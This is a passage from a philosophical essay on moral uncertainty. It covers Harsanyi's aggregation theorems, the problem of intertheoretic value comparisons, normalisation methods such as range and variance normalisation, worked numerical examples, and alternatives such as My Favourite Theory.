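Choices among lotteries reveal more than this, but not k itself. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.6 in T1 and uses a k of 2, while another has a credence of 0.75 and uses a k of 1. The first person's credence-weighted sums are 24 for A, 16.4 for B and 7.2 for C. The second person's are 15, 10.25 and 4.5. The first person's sums are all 1.6 times the second's, so they rank every option and every lottery identically. For example, both are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with about a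 55% chance of A and otherwise C.

An observer could infer from that indifference that a point on T1's scale counts three times as much as a point on T2's. But that ratio could come from a credence of 0.6 in T1 and a k of 2, since 0.6 × 2 / 0.4 = 3, or from a credence of 0.75 and a k of 1. A credence of 0.9 would fit with a k of one third, and a credence of 0.01 with a k of 297. Choices that satisfy Harsanyi's conditions are compatible with any credence in T1 strictly between 0 and 1.

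This matters if, for example, a friend thinks the decision-maker is too ready to choose A. The decision-maker may be overconfident in T1, or she may be exaggerating how much is at stake if T1 is true, and her choices fit both explanations equally well. In the first case she should re-examine the arguments for T1, but in the second case doing so would not correct the mistake.

Watching her change her mind does not help much either. Suppose both people see evidence that is twice as likely if T1 is true as if T2 is. By Bayes's rule, this doubles the odds that each gives to T1, from 1.5 to 3 for the first person and from 3 to 6 for the second. Multiplying these odds by their exchange rates of 2 and 1 shows that both people count T1's points six times as heavily as T2's, so their choices change but still match.

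### The dispute over whether the sum is utilitarian

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism's claim that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Sen replied, in a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". VNM utilities describe how a person ranks lotteries, and Harsanyi had not shown that they also measure how well her life goes.

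If people are cautious, the sum of their VNM utilities could rank policies differently from their total well-being. Suppose well-being can be measured on its own scale, and each person's VNM utility is the square root of her well-being, so she would turn down some gambles that raise her average well-being. One policy gives Ann 81 units of well-being and Bob 1, and a second gives them 36 each. The first produces more total well-being, 82 against 72, but the VNM utilities add up to 10 under the first and 12 under the second. With equal weights on these utilities, Harsanyi's sum favours the equal policy, which a classical utilitarian would reject. That policy would appeal to a prioritarian, who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

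Weymark developed the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Expected utility theory starts from an ordering of lotteries, and numbers other than VNM utilities represent that ordering equally well. Replacing each person's expected VNM utility with its cube leaves society's ranking the same, but the formula for it becomes a sum of cube roots. The original formula was a plain sum because of a convenient choice of numbers. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified, but he was still not satisfied with the proposal they built on it.

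Harsanyi complained that Sen wanted people to act as good utilitarians while using terminology that disguised the fact. Greaves agrees with him that the dispute is about words. Suppose someone with a cubic package asks whether a package "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate when the early utilitarians used it. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning consistent with its earlier use, rather than confusing two quantities. She thinks the word suits the VNM scale better than a physical measure, such as the number of intermediate states of pleasure between two experiences, because the VNM scale comes from judgements about how much a change matters.

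Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi differently. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and suppose that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Total well-being and a weighted sum of VNM utilities must then both represent her ranking of riskless outcomes. They prove that, if people's interests vary enough, this is possible only if each person's well-being is a VNM utility. A classical utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must therefore deny that the square-root case can arise. Greaves objects that this argument assumes from the start that "well-being" has a definite meaning apart from VNM utility, which she doubts.

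Her diagnosis seems right in one respect. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions and gives Ann and Bob equal weights on their VNM scales should choose the equal policy, whether or not they call themselves a utilitarian. But even if Harsanyi is right in this dispute, the theorem does not determine the weights. Weymark describes it as a case for "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that their own result allows unequal weights.

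Moral theories can raise the same problem about risk. Suppose T1 assigns 20 to A, 7 to B and 0 to C, but is risk-averse and values an even chance of A or C at 5 instead of 10. Someone combining theories could use T1's own valuation of the lottery, which puts it below B, or average T1's values for the outcomes, which puts it above B. Franz Dietrich and Brian Jabarian show that these approaches, which they call ex ante and ex post, both maximise expected value but can lead to different decisions. The two agree if every theory values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. Otherwise, someone who has decided to maximise expected value may still have to choose between them, as well as set an exchange rate between theories.

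### Imagining life as someone else

Another of Harsanyi's theorems looks better placed to supply a common unit. It concerns an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of society. In a note to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi specified that she would take on that person's attitudes and tastes as well as their circumstances. An outcome for her is therefore a pair of a person and their circumstances, such as being Ann with a banana or being Bob with a coconut. Philosophers call preferences over such pairs extended preferences.

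Extended preferences can settle how one person's gains compare with another's. Suppose the observer must choose between two coin tosses. In each, she becomes Ann if the coin lands heads and Bob if it lands tails. In the first toss, Ann has a banana and Bob has a coconut. In the second, the fruits are swapped. If she is indifferent, then on her scale having the banana instead of the coconut makes as much difference to Ann as to Bob. If she prefers the first toss, it makes more difference to Ann.

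In Greaves's statement of the theorem, the observer and all the individuals satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The observer also obeys a principle of acceptance, which requires that when she is certain to be Ann, she ranks lotteries as Ann does. She therefore ranks impartial lotteries by the sum of the individuals' expected VNM utilities. Her equal chance of being each person justifies equal weights, and her own preferences determine the units of utility.

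But the principle of acceptance does not determine what those preferences should be. A second observer could double the utility of everything that might happen to her as Ann. She would still rank Ann's lotteries as Ann does and Bob's as Bob does, but she would resolve conflicts between Ann and Bob differently. Two impartial observers could satisfy every axiom and still easily differ by the 3% that was enough to change the winner among the five people.

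Harsanyi later argued that observers would agree if they took into account everything that makes people's preferences differ. An observer who imagines having Ann's biology and upbringing should end up with Ann's preferences, because the same causes have the same effects. Broome objected that what causes a preference is different from what the preference is about. Even if everyone raised in Ann's household would come to love apples, people might still disagree about whether it is better to grow up there or in Bob's household.

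Harsanyi also argued that if two people show no observable difference, it would be gratuitous to suppose that one gets more satisfaction from the same things. Supposing so would not contradict logic, but it would violate the ordinary standards of inductive reasoning. He acknowledged that the argument is somewhat weaker when people differ in some observable way, such as sex, even if there is no evidence that the difference affects their satisfaction. His argument is a sensible account of how people make rough comparisons, such as judging that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. It probably rules out very large differences in scale between similar people, but not differences of 3%.

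The argument has no obvious counterpart for moral theories. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that uncertainty about values is formally comparable to the observer's uncertainty about who she will be, with credences in place of her equal chances. But two people have similar nervous systems, which is a reason to expect them to have similar capacities for pleasure and pain. We have no comparable reason to expect one point on T1's scale to equal one point on T2's.

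### Asking for credences separately

A decision-maker's statements, as well as her choices, can be evidence of her beliefs. She can say how confident she is in T1 or, if she finds numbers difficult, compare her confidence with the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn. Suppose she is as confident in T1 as she would be of drawing red from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100, and her choices show that T1's points count three times as much as T2's. If k is the number of T2 points equal in value to one T1 point, then (0.6 × k) / 0.4 = 3, so k = 2.

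With this extra information, an observer can test whether she is consistent. Suppose her reported credence in T1 falls to 0.5. If k is still 2, T1's points should now count only twice as much as T2's, and she should require about a 73% chance of A, up from 55%, before she trades a certain B for a lottery between A and C. If she does not, her exchange rate has changed, her reports are unreliable, or she is not maximising expected choiceworthiness.

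Passing this test would show that she uses a stable exchange rate of 2, but not that 2 is the right rate. Whether that is a shortcoming depends on what a comparison between theories is supposed to be. Stefan Riedener has proved representation theorems for uncertainty about which outcomes are better, using axioms similar to Harsanyi's. Roughly, if each theory and a person's overall ranking satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the overall ranking respects agreement among the theories, then she ranks options as though she were maximising expected value on some common scale. On his constructivist view, comparisons between theories result from reasonable deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty, and do not exist independently of these overall rankings.

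If Riedener is right, everything there is to know about k follows from credences and a reasonable overall ranking, so the ranking has to come before k. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in T1 who decides on reflection that she should choose A is committed to a k above 1.026. She cannot then defend A by appealing to that exchange rate, because it came from her decision to choose A. People who think the theories' stakes compare in some way regardless of what anyone concludes will want evidence for k that does not come from her ranking.

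The inference also depends on accurate credences, which are hard to get. Bets on T1 would not help much, since nobody could settle them and the value of the prize might depend on which theory was true. If T1's points count three times as much as T2's in her choices, and she can say only that her credence in T1 is between 0.5 and 0.7, then k could be anything from about 1.3 to 3. Close decisions require more precision than that. Even if everyone agreed that k was 1, A would beat B only if her credence in T1 were above about 0.606, and someone who says she is 60% sure rarely means to rule out 61%.

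## Comparing how much is at stake between moral theories

The moral theories themselves might provide evidence for the exchange rate k that does not come from a decision-maker's own ranking. James Hudson doubted this in 1989, as did Gracely in 1996. MEC needs a common unit, but each theory defines how much is at stake only in its own unit. According to Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Jacob Ross gave this difficulty its present name, the problem of intertheoretic value comparisons, in 2006.

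Even similar moral theories can lack a common unit for measuring how much is at stake. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. Halving average well-being to quadruple the population is therefore wrong under average utilitarianism, while failing to do so is wrong under total utilitarianism. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask which would be the greater wrong, and how anyone could begin to find out.

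Brian Hedden tried the obvious unit, which equates one unit of total well-being with one unit of average well-being. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and cut average well-being from 1 to 0.5. Total well-being would rise from 6 billion to 12 billion, so the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. In a passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote, Hedden calculates that MEC favours the policy unless the decision-maker is over 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Philosophers call this swamping. If the unit is instead set so that the two theories agree about the stakes in worlds of 10 to the power of 100 people, the average view swamps the total view, and MEC follows it in almost every real decision, even for someone who is much more confident in the total view.

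### Scepticism

Hudson and Gracely concluded that comparisons between theories are never possible, and John Broome concluded that they almost never are. Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives a general argument against such comparisons. If choiceworthiness consists only of a theory's ranking of lotteries, its unit is arbitrary, so there is no fact about how two theories' units compare.

MacAskill and colleagues reply with examples where the comparison seems easy. Two versions of utilitarianism might disagree only about whether animals count, and it seems obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. People also understand the claim that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination.

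A sceptic can answer that the remark about James and Jane is about rank. James ranks extramarital sex between jaywalking and lying, and Jane ranks it near the bottom of her list. This is a reasonable account of James and Jane, but it works less well for the two utilitarians. If animals count, many decisions about farms and fisheries matter more than saving one person, so saving a person ranks lower without seeming to matter any less.

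Some sceptics reject MEC altogether because of the hard cases. Tarsney thinks this argument proves too much, since nobody concludes that investors should stop maximising expected returns just because someone may find duties to family and country impossible to compare. He suggests sorting theories into "comparability classes", weighing them against each other within a class, and using some other method between classes, such as following the class one finds most plausible.

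Both sides of this argument rely on judgements about what seems comparable. Sceptics cite the average and total views, and their opponents cite the two utilitarians. These examples will not persuade a sceptic who distrusts all such judgements. But a sceptic who says that comparisons are never possible has to explain away every case where comparison seems easy, whereas an opponent can accept that comparison is impossible in most of the hard cases.

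### Content that theories share

In the easy cases, the theories agree about part of morality. Ross proposes finding two options whose difference in value is not in dispute, and scaling the theories so that they give that difference the same size. Andrew Sepielli proposed in 2009 that the theories need only agree on a ratio of differences, but this can produce conflicting scales. Suppose one theory assigns 0, 1 and 2 to three ways of spending an evening, and the same values to three ways of voting. A second theory assigns 0, 1 and 2 to the evenings but 0, 5 and 10 to the votes. The ratios match in both sets, but matching the evenings makes the theories' units equal, while matching the votes makes one unit of the first equal to five of the second. Sepielli gave up the proposal for this reason in 2010, and MacAskill made the same objection in 2014.

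Tarsney looks instead for agreement about why something matters. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does as well. Let p be her credence that only pleasure matters. Call a unit of pleasure a hedon, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty matters. The expected value of an option is then

hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

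If p is 0.7, a museum that provides 6 hedons and 15 aesthetons scores 6 + 0.3 × 15 = 10.5, and beats a funfair that provides 10 hedons and no beauty. Devon's decision about the fish curry worked in the same way, with his own enjoyment as the shared value. Two theories with no direct overlap, such as one that values only pleasure and one that values only knowledge, become comparable if Clara also gives some credence to a theory that values both.

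The shared content can also be a rule. Tarsney imagines David, who is certain that an absolute prohibition applies whenever the chance of violating it is above 50%. David could kill Thomas to stop him killing ten people, but Thomas may be an innocent threat, and David is unsure whether killing innocent threats is forbidden. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that Thomas is innocent and, independently, a 70% chance that killing innocent threats is wrong, the chance of a violation is 42%, so he may kill Thomas without having to compare how much is at stake under each moral theory.

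But theories that value the same thing need not value it equally. Clara might think that pleasure is objectively valuable if it is the only thing that matters, but that if beauty matters too, both are valuable only because people care about them. A unit of pleasure may then not have the same value in both cases. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, therefore counts a theory's explanation of why things are valuable as part of the content that determines how its values compare with another theory's.

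Such explanations are not always available. Tarsney's Simone is unsure whether to count everyone's interests equally or to give people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of people above it. The unequal theory might give the badly off more weight than the equal theory does, or it might give the better off less. If it rests on an idea such as fairness, which adds a reason to help the badly off, the badly off get more weight. If the double weight has no further explanation, Tarsney thinks Simone can still say that a badly off person's interests count for between one and two times as much on the unequal theory as on the equal one. He calls this rough comparability. If k in the running example were also limited to between 1 and 2, A would win for any k above 1.026 and B would win otherwise.

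An advantage of this approach is that philosophers can find evidence against a comparison by reading the theories, without first comparing amounts of value. For example, showing that two theories explain the value of pleasure differently gives a reason to doubt the comparison between them. The approach still relies on the judgement that the same explanation implies the same amount of value. That judgement is hard to reject, but it helps only with theories that have enough in common.

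### Setting the unit from the shape of the valuations

If two theories share no content, one can still look at the pattern of their numbers. Normalisation methods pick some statistic of each theory's valuations and set k so that the statistic is equal for all theories. In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available option as equally good and its worst as equally bad, which he called the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. The formula is

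CW*(x) = CW(x) / (max CW − min CW).

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend equalising the variance:

CW*(x) = (CW(x) − m) / s,

where m is the theory's mean valuation and s is the standard deviation, meaning the square root of the average of (CW(x) − m)². Statisticians know the results as z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no unit in common. Subtracting the mean makes no difference to the decision, because it changes every option's score by the same amount.

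In the running example, T1 assigns 20, 7 and 0 to A, B and C, and T2 assigns 0, 20 and 18. Both ranges are 20, so Lockhart's method sets k at 1. With credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, B wins by 12.2 to 12.0. For the variance method, T1's values have a mean of 9 and a variance of (11² + 2² + 9²) / 3, or about 68.7. T2's have a mean of about 12.67 and a variance of about 80.9. The standard deviations are about 8.29 and 8.99, so k is 8.99 / 8.29, or about 1.085. This is above the threshold of 1.026, so A wins by about 13.02 to 12.56.

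Statistics offers other measures, and Sen and Sepielli each mentioned one to argue that equal ranges are arbitrary. Sen's amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli's equalises the distance from the mean to the best.

| Statistic made equal | T1 | T2 | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 | 20 | 1 | B |
| Average distance from the median | 6.67 | 6.67 | 1 | B |
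| Average difference between two options | 13.33 | 13.33 | 1 | B |
| Standard deviation | 8.29 | 8.99 | 1.085 | A |
| Best minus mean | 11 | 7.33 | 0.667 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 9 | 12.67 | 1.407 | A |

The agreement among the first three rows supports B less than it appears to, because with only three options those statistics are always fixed multiples of one another and must give the same k. With more options, they can give different values of k.

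Theories that already share a unit have to be normalized together. For example, two utilitarian theories may agree about the value of human lives while only one of them counts animals. More is at stake in the world if animals count, so giving both theories the same variance would shrink the values of the one that counts animals, and the two would no longer agree about human lives. MacAskill and colleagues therefore treat such theories as a group and set the group's combined variance equal to the variance of each theory outside it. For theories that only rank options, they use Borda scores in place of valuations.

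### The argument from equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deny that the choice of statistic is arbitrary. They judge the candidates by a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have, in some sense, equal influence over decisions.

The methods in the last two rows of the table give different weights to a theory and its mirror image, though one would expect the two to count equally. Suppose one theory rates most options nearly as good as the best and a few as terrible, and a second reverses those valuations. Equalising the distance from the mean to the best option scales up the first theory's valuations, because its best option is close to its mean, while equalising the distance from the worst option to the mean scales up the second's. Sepielli's statistic scales up T2 in this way because T2 has two options near the top and one far below.

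Range normalisation passes this test but has trouble with theories that put every option into one of two categories. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong and nearly everything else is equally fine. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories are given equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say this would remain true if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. If a life of agony counts as −1 and a happy life as +1, the lie would still be as bad as losing about 200 happy lives.

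They also have a geometrical argument, which treats each theory as a point with one coordinate for each option. T1 is the point (20, 7, 0). A theory that was indifferent among the options would be a point with equal coordinates, such as (9, 9, 9), and would have no influence on the choice. So the distance from a theory to the nearest indifferent point is a natural measure of its influence. For T1 the nearest such point is (9, 9, 9), and by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is √(11² + 2² + 9²), or about 14.35. For T2 the distance is about 15.58. The ratio of T2's distance to T1's is again 1.085, because this distance is always proportional to the standard deviation when the number of options is fixed.

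That result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the gaps in each coordinate, as when walking along city blocks, equal say requires equalising the average distance from the median. If distance is the largest single gap, equal say requires equal ranges. These two measures are the ends of an infinite family, in which only straight-line distance treats all directions alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously correct, and that a preference among the three may be a matter of mathematical taste.

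Their other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose the decision-maker's credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount. If nothing is known in advance about how her other credences favour the options, the chance that this changes her choice between two options is proportional to the difference between them on that theory. Equalising that chance for all theories equalises the average difference between options, the third row of the table. But changing a trivial decision advances a theory's aims less than changing an important one. The amount gained is also the difference between the two options, so multiplying it by the chance of changing the decision gives a quantity proportional to the squared difference. The average squared difference between options is proportional to the variance, so equalising this expected gain for all theories equalises their variance.

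Measuring the gain requires a unit, which normalisation is supposed to supply. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure it on the scale produced by the normalisation under test. They prove, under assumptions of ignorance about which options and theories the decision-maker will face, that only variance normalisation gives all theories equal power by its own measure. The test is circular, but it can still rule out methods, since giving all theories equal ranges fails by its own measure. It tests internal consistency, so a method could pass without getting the stakes right.

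A deeper doubt is whether theories should have equal say at all. Theories, unlike people, cannot complain of being ignored, and if very little is at stake on some theory, it seems accurate to represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection and report that they disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think equal say matters more if the aim is to stop extreme theories from dominating, or to find a common scale for theories that have no true comparison. With either aim, the normalised k does not represent a fact about the theories' stakes, so no such fact could show it to be wrong. Cases like Sophie's can still count against a method, but anyone who judges that absolutism has too much influence over Sophie is also judging how much weight the lie should have against her family's lives, and therefore what k should be.

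### Normalising over the menu or over everything

Lockhart applied his method to whatever options were available at the time. This makes k easy to calculate, but it also means that adding an option can change k. For example, we could add to the running example an option D that scores 0 on T1 and 10 on T2. B is better than D on both theories, so D is not a serious contender. But adding D lowers T1's standard deviation from 8.29 to 8.17 and T2's from 8.99 to 7.87. Under equal variance, k falls from 1.085 to about 0.964, and B replaces A as the winner, by 12.05 to 11.57.

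Adding D does not affect the equal-ranges method, because D's scores lie inside the existing ranges. Adding an option E that scores 0 on T1 and −1 on T2 changes the winner from B to A, even though A and B are both better than E on both theories. T2's range becomes 21 and k becomes 1.05, so A beats B by 12.6 to 12.41. The Borda count had the same weakness, but there the extra option changed scores directly, while here it changes how much each theory's whole scale is worth.

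With only two options, every method in the table gives the same answer. Each theory has just one difference between options, and equalising any of the six statistics makes that difference the same size for every theory. The side with more credence then wins, however much is at stake for the other side. So if three equally credible theories rank A, B and C as the voters in Condorcet's cycle did, these methods will favour A over B, B over C and C over A in separate decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation over the menu produces cycles of this kind. Tarsney notes that Lockhart's version can also require a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory the person believes possible.

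They recommend normalising over everything the decision-maker might ever face. This means taking each theory's expected variance across all possible menus and setting k so that the theories' expected variances are equal. Telling a lie can then matter little for utilitarianism and a lot for Kant's ethics, a difference that menu normalisation rules out. Sepielli considered equalising the best and worst conceivable options, but most consequentialist theories have no best or worst option. A variance can exist without them, though it need not be finite.

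The values of A, B and C are now very little help in working out k. Suppose the expected variance is 16 on T1 and 81 on T2. Then k is 9 / 4 = 2.25, and A wins easily. If the expected variance is 324 on T1 and 81 on T2, k is 0.5, and A comes last. To know which k is right, the decision-maker would have to know where these three options stand among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people will often have very little idea of this. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a procedure for reaching it.

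The method also needs a measure of how likely each option is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", roughly her beliefs before any evidence. They reject using her current beliefs because k would then change as she learned about the world. On some accounts of probability, the fundamental prior is just a fact about her psychology. The method could then require two people who agree about every moral theory and every credence to act differently because they started with different expectations about which choices they would face.

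Under this measure, the verdict in Sophie's case depends on how many of all possible options involve a lie. Suppose the standard deviation on her utilitarian theory is worth 100 lives. If half of the options involve a lie, the absolutist theory's standard deviation is half the badness of a lie, so a lie is as bad as losing 200 lives. At her 1% credence in absolutism, the lie counts as much as two lives, and she may lie to save a family of four. But if only one option in 10,000 involves a lie, the standard deviation is about a hundredth of the badness of a lie. A lie is then as bad as losing 10,000 lives and counts as much as 100 at her credence, so she must let her family die. Variance normalisation therefore gives each violation more weight the rarer violations are, and it avoids the verdict that counted against equal ranges only if prohibited options are common enough.

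### A scale outside the theories

Variance normalisation does not require there to be facts about how much is at stake in one moral theory compared with another. William MacAskill once argued that there are such facts. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, he held that choiceworthiness is like electric charge. An object has the same amount of charge whether people measure it in coulombs or faradays. Similarly, if a theory is true, an option could have a certain amount of choiceworthiness on a universal scale that does not belong to any of the theories.

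A universal scale makes straightforward sense of the remark about James and Jane, and of other comparisons between theories with little in common. It also allows two theories to rank every option and every lottery identically while far more is at stake on one than on the other. That is coherent, but it is hard to see how anyone could discover such a difference. Physicists learn about charge because charged objects attract and repel each other. Amounts of choiceworthiness have no known effects except through people thinking about them, and a person's choices reveal only the weight they give a theory multiplied by the theory's scale. Evidence about the universal scale would therefore have to come from intuitions about comparisons, which the scale was supposed to explain.

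Riedener's constructivism replaces the scale with ideal deliberation, governed by certain norms for forming beliefs. This assumes less about what exists, and a proposed k could still be wrong because the deliberation behind it was hasty or inconsistent. But two careful people could deliberate under the same norms and settle on 1.0 and 1.1. Unless the norms favour one of these values, constructivism gives neither person reason to think the other mistaken. Saying that better norms would have led them to agree helps only if someone can tell which norms are better without looking at the values of k they produce.

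### Asking the decision-maker

Jennifer Carr proposes leaving theories out altogether. People can have beliefs about how choiceworthy an option really is, whatever theory turns out to be true, just as they can have beliefs about tomorrow's temperature without choosing among theories of the weather. If u(a) is the true choiceworthiness of option a, and cr is the decision-maker's credence, the quantity to maximise is

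the sum over every possible value v of cr(u(a) = v) × v.

Since all these values are candidates for one quantity, they already have one unit.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts that the formula works for someone who has such credences, but asks how that person could justify them. He imagines a man torn between two moral philosophers, Peter Singer and W. D. Ross, over whether to eat fish. The man finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one mathematical function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends maximising another. The man is no longer thinking about theories, but he has no reason to suppose that the two functions use the same unit.

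Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose own intuitions conflict. She sets the value of eating the fish at 1 if animal suffering is negligible, and the value of abstaining at −1. Using the same unit, she then supposes that animal and human suffering matter equally. Abstaining is still −1, since her disappointment at missing the meal is the same, but eating the fish becomes −6. With equal credences, eating has an expected value of −2.5 and abstaining −1, so she asks for the fish to be taken away. Aboodi argues that Inti's comparison can be justified because she built both hypotheses herself in a single unit.

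He adds that she could equally call each hypothesis a theory, so leaving theories out is not what solved her problem. The fixed −1 serves as shared content, much as pleasure did for Clara. The answer also depends on the −6. At −3 the two options would tie, and at −2 she would eat the fish. To justify choosing −6 over −2, Inti can only consult her intuitions about how bad eating the fish would be compared with missing lunch. Carr's proposal doesn't help the man with the blog post and the manuscript find an exchange rate.

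Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes replacing the value a theory assigns to an option, which MEC uses, with how much the decision-maker would desire the option, supposing the theory were true. The decision-maker would then maximise the credence-weighted sum of those desires. Because one person's desires are a single psychological quantity, there are no separate scales to align. The method also works for theories with no quantities, such as the Ten Commandments, because people can suppose that lying is forbidden and consider how much they would still want to lie.

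Suppose a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which assigns 1,000 to giving her winnings to a malaria charity and 10 to giving them to her family. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours relatives, which assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to the family. MEC recommends the charity, which has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for the family. On Makins's account, she can use the strengths of her desires instead of the theories' values. If these match except that she would desire the gift to charity at less than 40 if the impartial theory were true, she should give the money to her family.

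Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating things, so desires formed under different suppositions are not comparable. Makins answers that people make such comparisons constantly, as when they want to go to the beach more if it is sunny than if it rains. That seems right, and it makes this the proposal most open to ordinary evidence. A psychologist could find that the winner's reported desires shift from week to week or fail to predict what she does, without having to judge how two theories compare.

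A drawback of this approach is that the evidence concerns the person deciding, not the moral theories. Makins wants an account of what best serves her ends, and does not require her to care about morality to any particular degree. She can keep a demanding theory from dominating her decisions by caring less about morality in the case where that theory is true. Makins accepts that others may criticise her for this. But if she wants to know how much she ought to care, she still faces the original problem of comparing how much is at stake between the theories.

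### Comparisons that seem absurd

Some values of k seem ridiculous even if nobody can say exactly what k is. Tarsney describes someone who divides her belief equally between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. She could push one innocent person in front of a trolley to save another innocent person and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. Under utilitarianism the two lives cancel out, so pushing is better only by the value of the car repair. Surely that benefit matters less under utilitarianism than the wrongness of killing does under Kant's ethics, especially if the car's owner is rich and well insured.

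A similar judgement sets an upper limit on the exchange rate between the two theories. On a moderate Kantian theory, breaking a promise to return a library book on time is wrong, but surely less important than a million lives are to a utilitarian. Suppose killing is 1,000 times as bad as breaking the promise on the first theory, and a life is worth 10,000 car repairs on the second. If k is the number of car repairs that are as important as the promise, the trolley case requires k to be above 0.001 and the library case requires it to be below 10 billion. These judgements exclude infinitely many exchange rates but still leave a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. Harder cases would narrow the range, but people would be less sure of their judgements about them.

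Limits like these depend on the sizes of the differences between options, so they do not apply to a theory that only ranks options. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives a reason to doubt that any such theory is credible. The theory would rank donating $4,999 to a malaria charity below donating $5,000, and bombing a school below both, without implying that the gap between bombing the school and donating $4,999 is larger than the gap between the two donations. A more believable theory might leave the sizes of many differences vague but still treat some as much larger than others, which is enough to set a rough limit on k.

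How useful a limit is depends on the credences. In the running example, limits of 0.2 and 5 would leave all three rankings possible. But if the credence in T1 rose from 0.6 to 0.9, A would beat B for any k above about 0.17, and any rate within those limits would give the same winner.

The judgement about the car is either a comparison between theories or a judgement about what to do that stands in for one. Ross suggested inferring the exchange rate from judgements of the second kind. A sceptic could explain these judgements by rank, since killing is near the bottom of any Kantian list and a car repair is nowhere near the top of a utilitarian one. Still, people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics would refuse to push. It would be odd to discard that agreement because it concerns a comparison, when the premises of most moral arguments have no better support. Sen's remark about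 Nero and the other Romans has the same kind of support.

Philosophers disagree about cases in which someone has a tiny credence in a theory that assigns enormous stakes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a near-absolutist theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10 to the power of 100 lives. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.0001% in this theory and is otherwise a utilitarian. The two theories seem to agree about the value of saving a life, so the shared-content approach can use that value as a natural unit for comparing them. In that unit, the risk of wrongdoing outweighs 10 to the power of 94 lives, so she should not lie to save any number of people who could actually exist. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this perverse, just as Hedden called his own result about population "crazy". However, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who have studied the population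 case in depth, are inclined to accept that the total view swamps the average view.

Someone who rejects such a result can blame the exchange rate, the credence or MEC itself. If MEC is sound, rejecting the result only sets an upper limit on the credence multiplied by k, so even a tiny credence may have been too large. Tarsney's trolley case avoids this ambiguity because it fixes the credences at one half each.

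## Moral parliaments, bargaining and other methods without a common scale

Someone who finds no proposed value of k convincing can look for a method that doesn't need one. Some methods use only credences and rankings, while others use the strengths each theory assigns but never add one theory's numbers to another's. All of them can handle the running example, in which T1 has credence 0.6 and assigns 20, 7 and 0 to A, B and C, and T2 has credence 0.4 and assigns 0, 20 and 18. But each method needs some other commitment, and changing that commitment can change the winner.

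### Following the most credible theory

The simplest method is to do whatever the most credible theory recommends. Gracely endorsed a version of this in 1996, and Gustafsson and Torpman did in 2014. Critics call it My Favourite Theory. In the running example it picks A, because T1 has the higher credence, 0.6 to 0.4.

A common objection is that the method ignores stakes. It would pick A even if A were only slightly better according to T1 and catastrophic according to T2. Gustafsson points out that this objection depends on comparing stakes across theories, so people who think such comparisons are meaningless have no reason to accept it.

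An objection about how theories are counted does not have this weakness. Suppose T1 comes in two variants that agree about A, B and C, and the decision-maker has a credence of 0.3 in each. T2 is now her favourite theory, at 0.4, so she should choose B. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) describes someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If her 90% is spread evenly over ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has only 9%, and she must follow egoism.

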